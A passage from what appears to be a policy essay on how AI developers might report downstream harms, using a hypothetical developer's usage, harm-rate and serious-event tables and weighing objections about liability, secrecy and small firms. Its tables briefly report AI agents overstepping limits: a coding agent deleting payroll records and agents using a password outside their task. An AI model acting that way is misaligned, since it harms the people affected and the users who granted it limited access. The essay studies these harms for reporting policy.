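| Own chatbot | 300 million | Full text |
| Interface, standard contract | 500 million | Full text for 30 days |
| Interface, no-retention contract | 150 million | Number of classifier flags |
| Cloud reseller | 50 million | Volume only |
| T4 Open on three commercial hosts | 100 million | Volume only |
| T4 Open elsewhere | Unknown (2 million downloads) | Nothing |

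Tarnside can read 800 million of the 1.1 billion conversations it knows about, or 73%. The share of all use that it can read is lower, but nobody knows by how much. The next table lists the harms it found.

| Harm | Known events | Estimated rate (95% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraudulent messages | 9,000 accounts closed | 300 per million conversations (155 to 524) | 12 cases in a random sample of 40,000 readable conversations |
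| Serious injury from delayed care | 6 patients, one of whom died | 15 per million patients (6 to 33) | Hospitals' review of 400,000 cases |
| Data loss caused by agents | 31, one of them serious | No estimate | Customers' reports |
| Cybercrime using T4 Open | 1 serious | No estimate | Police |
| Near misses: agents used a password outside their task, without loss | 14 | No estimate | Logs and customers' reports |
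| Catastrophe (over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) | None known | Up to 3 a year | Two models in use for half a year each |

Tarnside states its own role in the serious events, using the terms of the UN Guiding Principles. Each event would also carry a shared identifier, so that nobody counts it again in a hospital's or software firm's report.

| Serious event | Tarnside's role | Action |
|---|---|---|
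| A triage tool gave low ratings to six patients who needed urgent care | Contributed: its tests had found worse ratings for symptoms described in a second language, and it took ten weeks to warn customers | Warned all health customers; now requires a nurse's check at night |
| A coding agent deleted payroll records, and 2,100 people got their wages four days late | Directly linked: no earlier warning | T4 now asks for confirmation before it deletes stored data |
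| Criminals used a fine-tuned copy of T4 Open in an attack that closed 14 schools for two days | Undetermined: no contact with the users | Nothing possible for existing copies; stricter tests before the next open release |

The remaining fields are short:

- Exclusions: effects on the quality of public information, because no workable measure exists, and harms among the reseller's customers, because the reseller shares only volumes.
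- Search effort: investigators found 60 of 200 fraudulent accounts that a separate team had planted.
- Deployers' data: 140 of the 400 customers that Tarnside asked for figures replied.
- Outside checks: an accounting firm confirmed that the sample was random and the sums were right. It did not check whether the reported harms had occurred.

These fields change how readers should interpret the counts. Investigators found 30% of the planted accounts, with an uncertainty interval of about 24% to 37%. If real fraudulent accounts are as easy to find as planted ones, the 9,000 closed accounts suggest a total of about 30,000, with a range of 25,000 to 37,000. The injury rate comes from hospitals that agreed to review their records, and the 260 customers that didn't reply may have worse results.

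T4 Open has only one known event, but Tarnside can't see any of its conversations. Scope 3's exemption for intermediate products would allow broader exclusions than these.

### Objections to requiring such a statement

Tarnside's lawyers would probably object first to the word "contributed", because the family of the patient who died could use it in court, along with the ten-week delay. One answer is to put the developer's role and the detailed chain of events in a confidential annex for the authority. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports from public records requests and doesn't stop a large developer from arguing that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

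This protection is incomplete, because an exemption from records requests doesn't prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own documents. It also keeps information from others who need it. Hospitals need to know immediately about the model's weakness with symptoms described in a second language, so the duty to warn deployers should stay outside the confidential part. An anonymised yearly summary won't help hospitals much. There are so few frontier developers that readers could easily identify the company behind a well-known incident, and if officials made the details vague enough to prevent this, readers would learn very little. Publishing the developer's role could also raise the same constitutional problem in the United States as California's scope 3 rule.

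Trade secrets are easier to protect. Competitors could learn from the routes table how much Tarnside sells through its reseller, so the public version could use ranges, such as 25 to 100 million conversations. Under SB 53, developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as possible and keep the full text for five years. The developer still decides what to redact, so someone needs to check that it hasn't used the exception to hide embarrassing facts. Illinois's auditors could perhaps do this from 2028, though their job is to check compliance with the law, not to confirm harm figures. Uuk summarises an open letter that makes a similar complaint about the EU, where the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

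Some details would also help attackers. If Tarnside explained how the criminals had fine-tuned T4 Open, others could copy them. A statement can describe the harm and give the number of victims immediately, but keep the method in the annex until Tarnside has fixed the weakness. For a hosted model, that may take days. Tarnside can't fix copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, so the method might have to stay secret indefinitely, even though other developers need it to test their own models. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass such information to vulnerable companies. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but an attack that works on one company's model may well work on another's.

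The work would be hardest for small developers. Reading 40,000 conversations at two minutes each takes about 1,300 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. A firm with only enough staff to read 4,000 would expect to find about one fraud, which is too few to estimate a rate. The usual solution is a size threshold. In California, only developers with revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework, and small signatories of the EU's code can give less detail in their Model Reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that for most incidents developers could send a brief notice first and a fuller periodic report later, so that staff can deal with the problem before writing about it in detail.

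A threshold based on revenue or computing power could miss a ten-person firm whose free open-weight model runs in thousands of clinics. SB 53 states that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. For a downstream statement, a threshold based on the number of people affected by high-stakes uses would make more sense. A developer below it could just list its known serious events and its release routes. But the threshold would be hard to apply to open-weight models, whose reach is often unknown.

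The hardest objection to answer seems to be that developers' reports draw attention away from deployers. Tarnside can improve how T4 rates symptoms described in a second language, but the clinic decides whether a nurse is on duty at night, and the nurse might prevent more injuries than a better model. If only Tarnside has to report, regulators may spend their time on model tests and overlook the clinic's staffing. A long statement from the developer could also mislead a hospital into thinking someone else has already checked its use of the tool.

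The law could instead require both deployers and developers to report serious events. The deployer would report how many people the event affected and what checks were in place, and the developer would report the model version, the relevant tests and any earlier warnings. Both would use the same event number. The EU already has some of these elements. The AI Act has separate rules on incident reports for other companies in the chain, and from 2 December 2027 certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, according to Uuk. But these assessments are forecasts, so they won't show how many patients later waited too long. The incident-reporting duties in California and New York apply only to developers.

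Paired duties would also take up hospitals' time and give them the same incentive developers have to avoid looking for harms. Some harms also have no deployer who would report them, as when the criminals who closed the schools ran T4 Open themselves.
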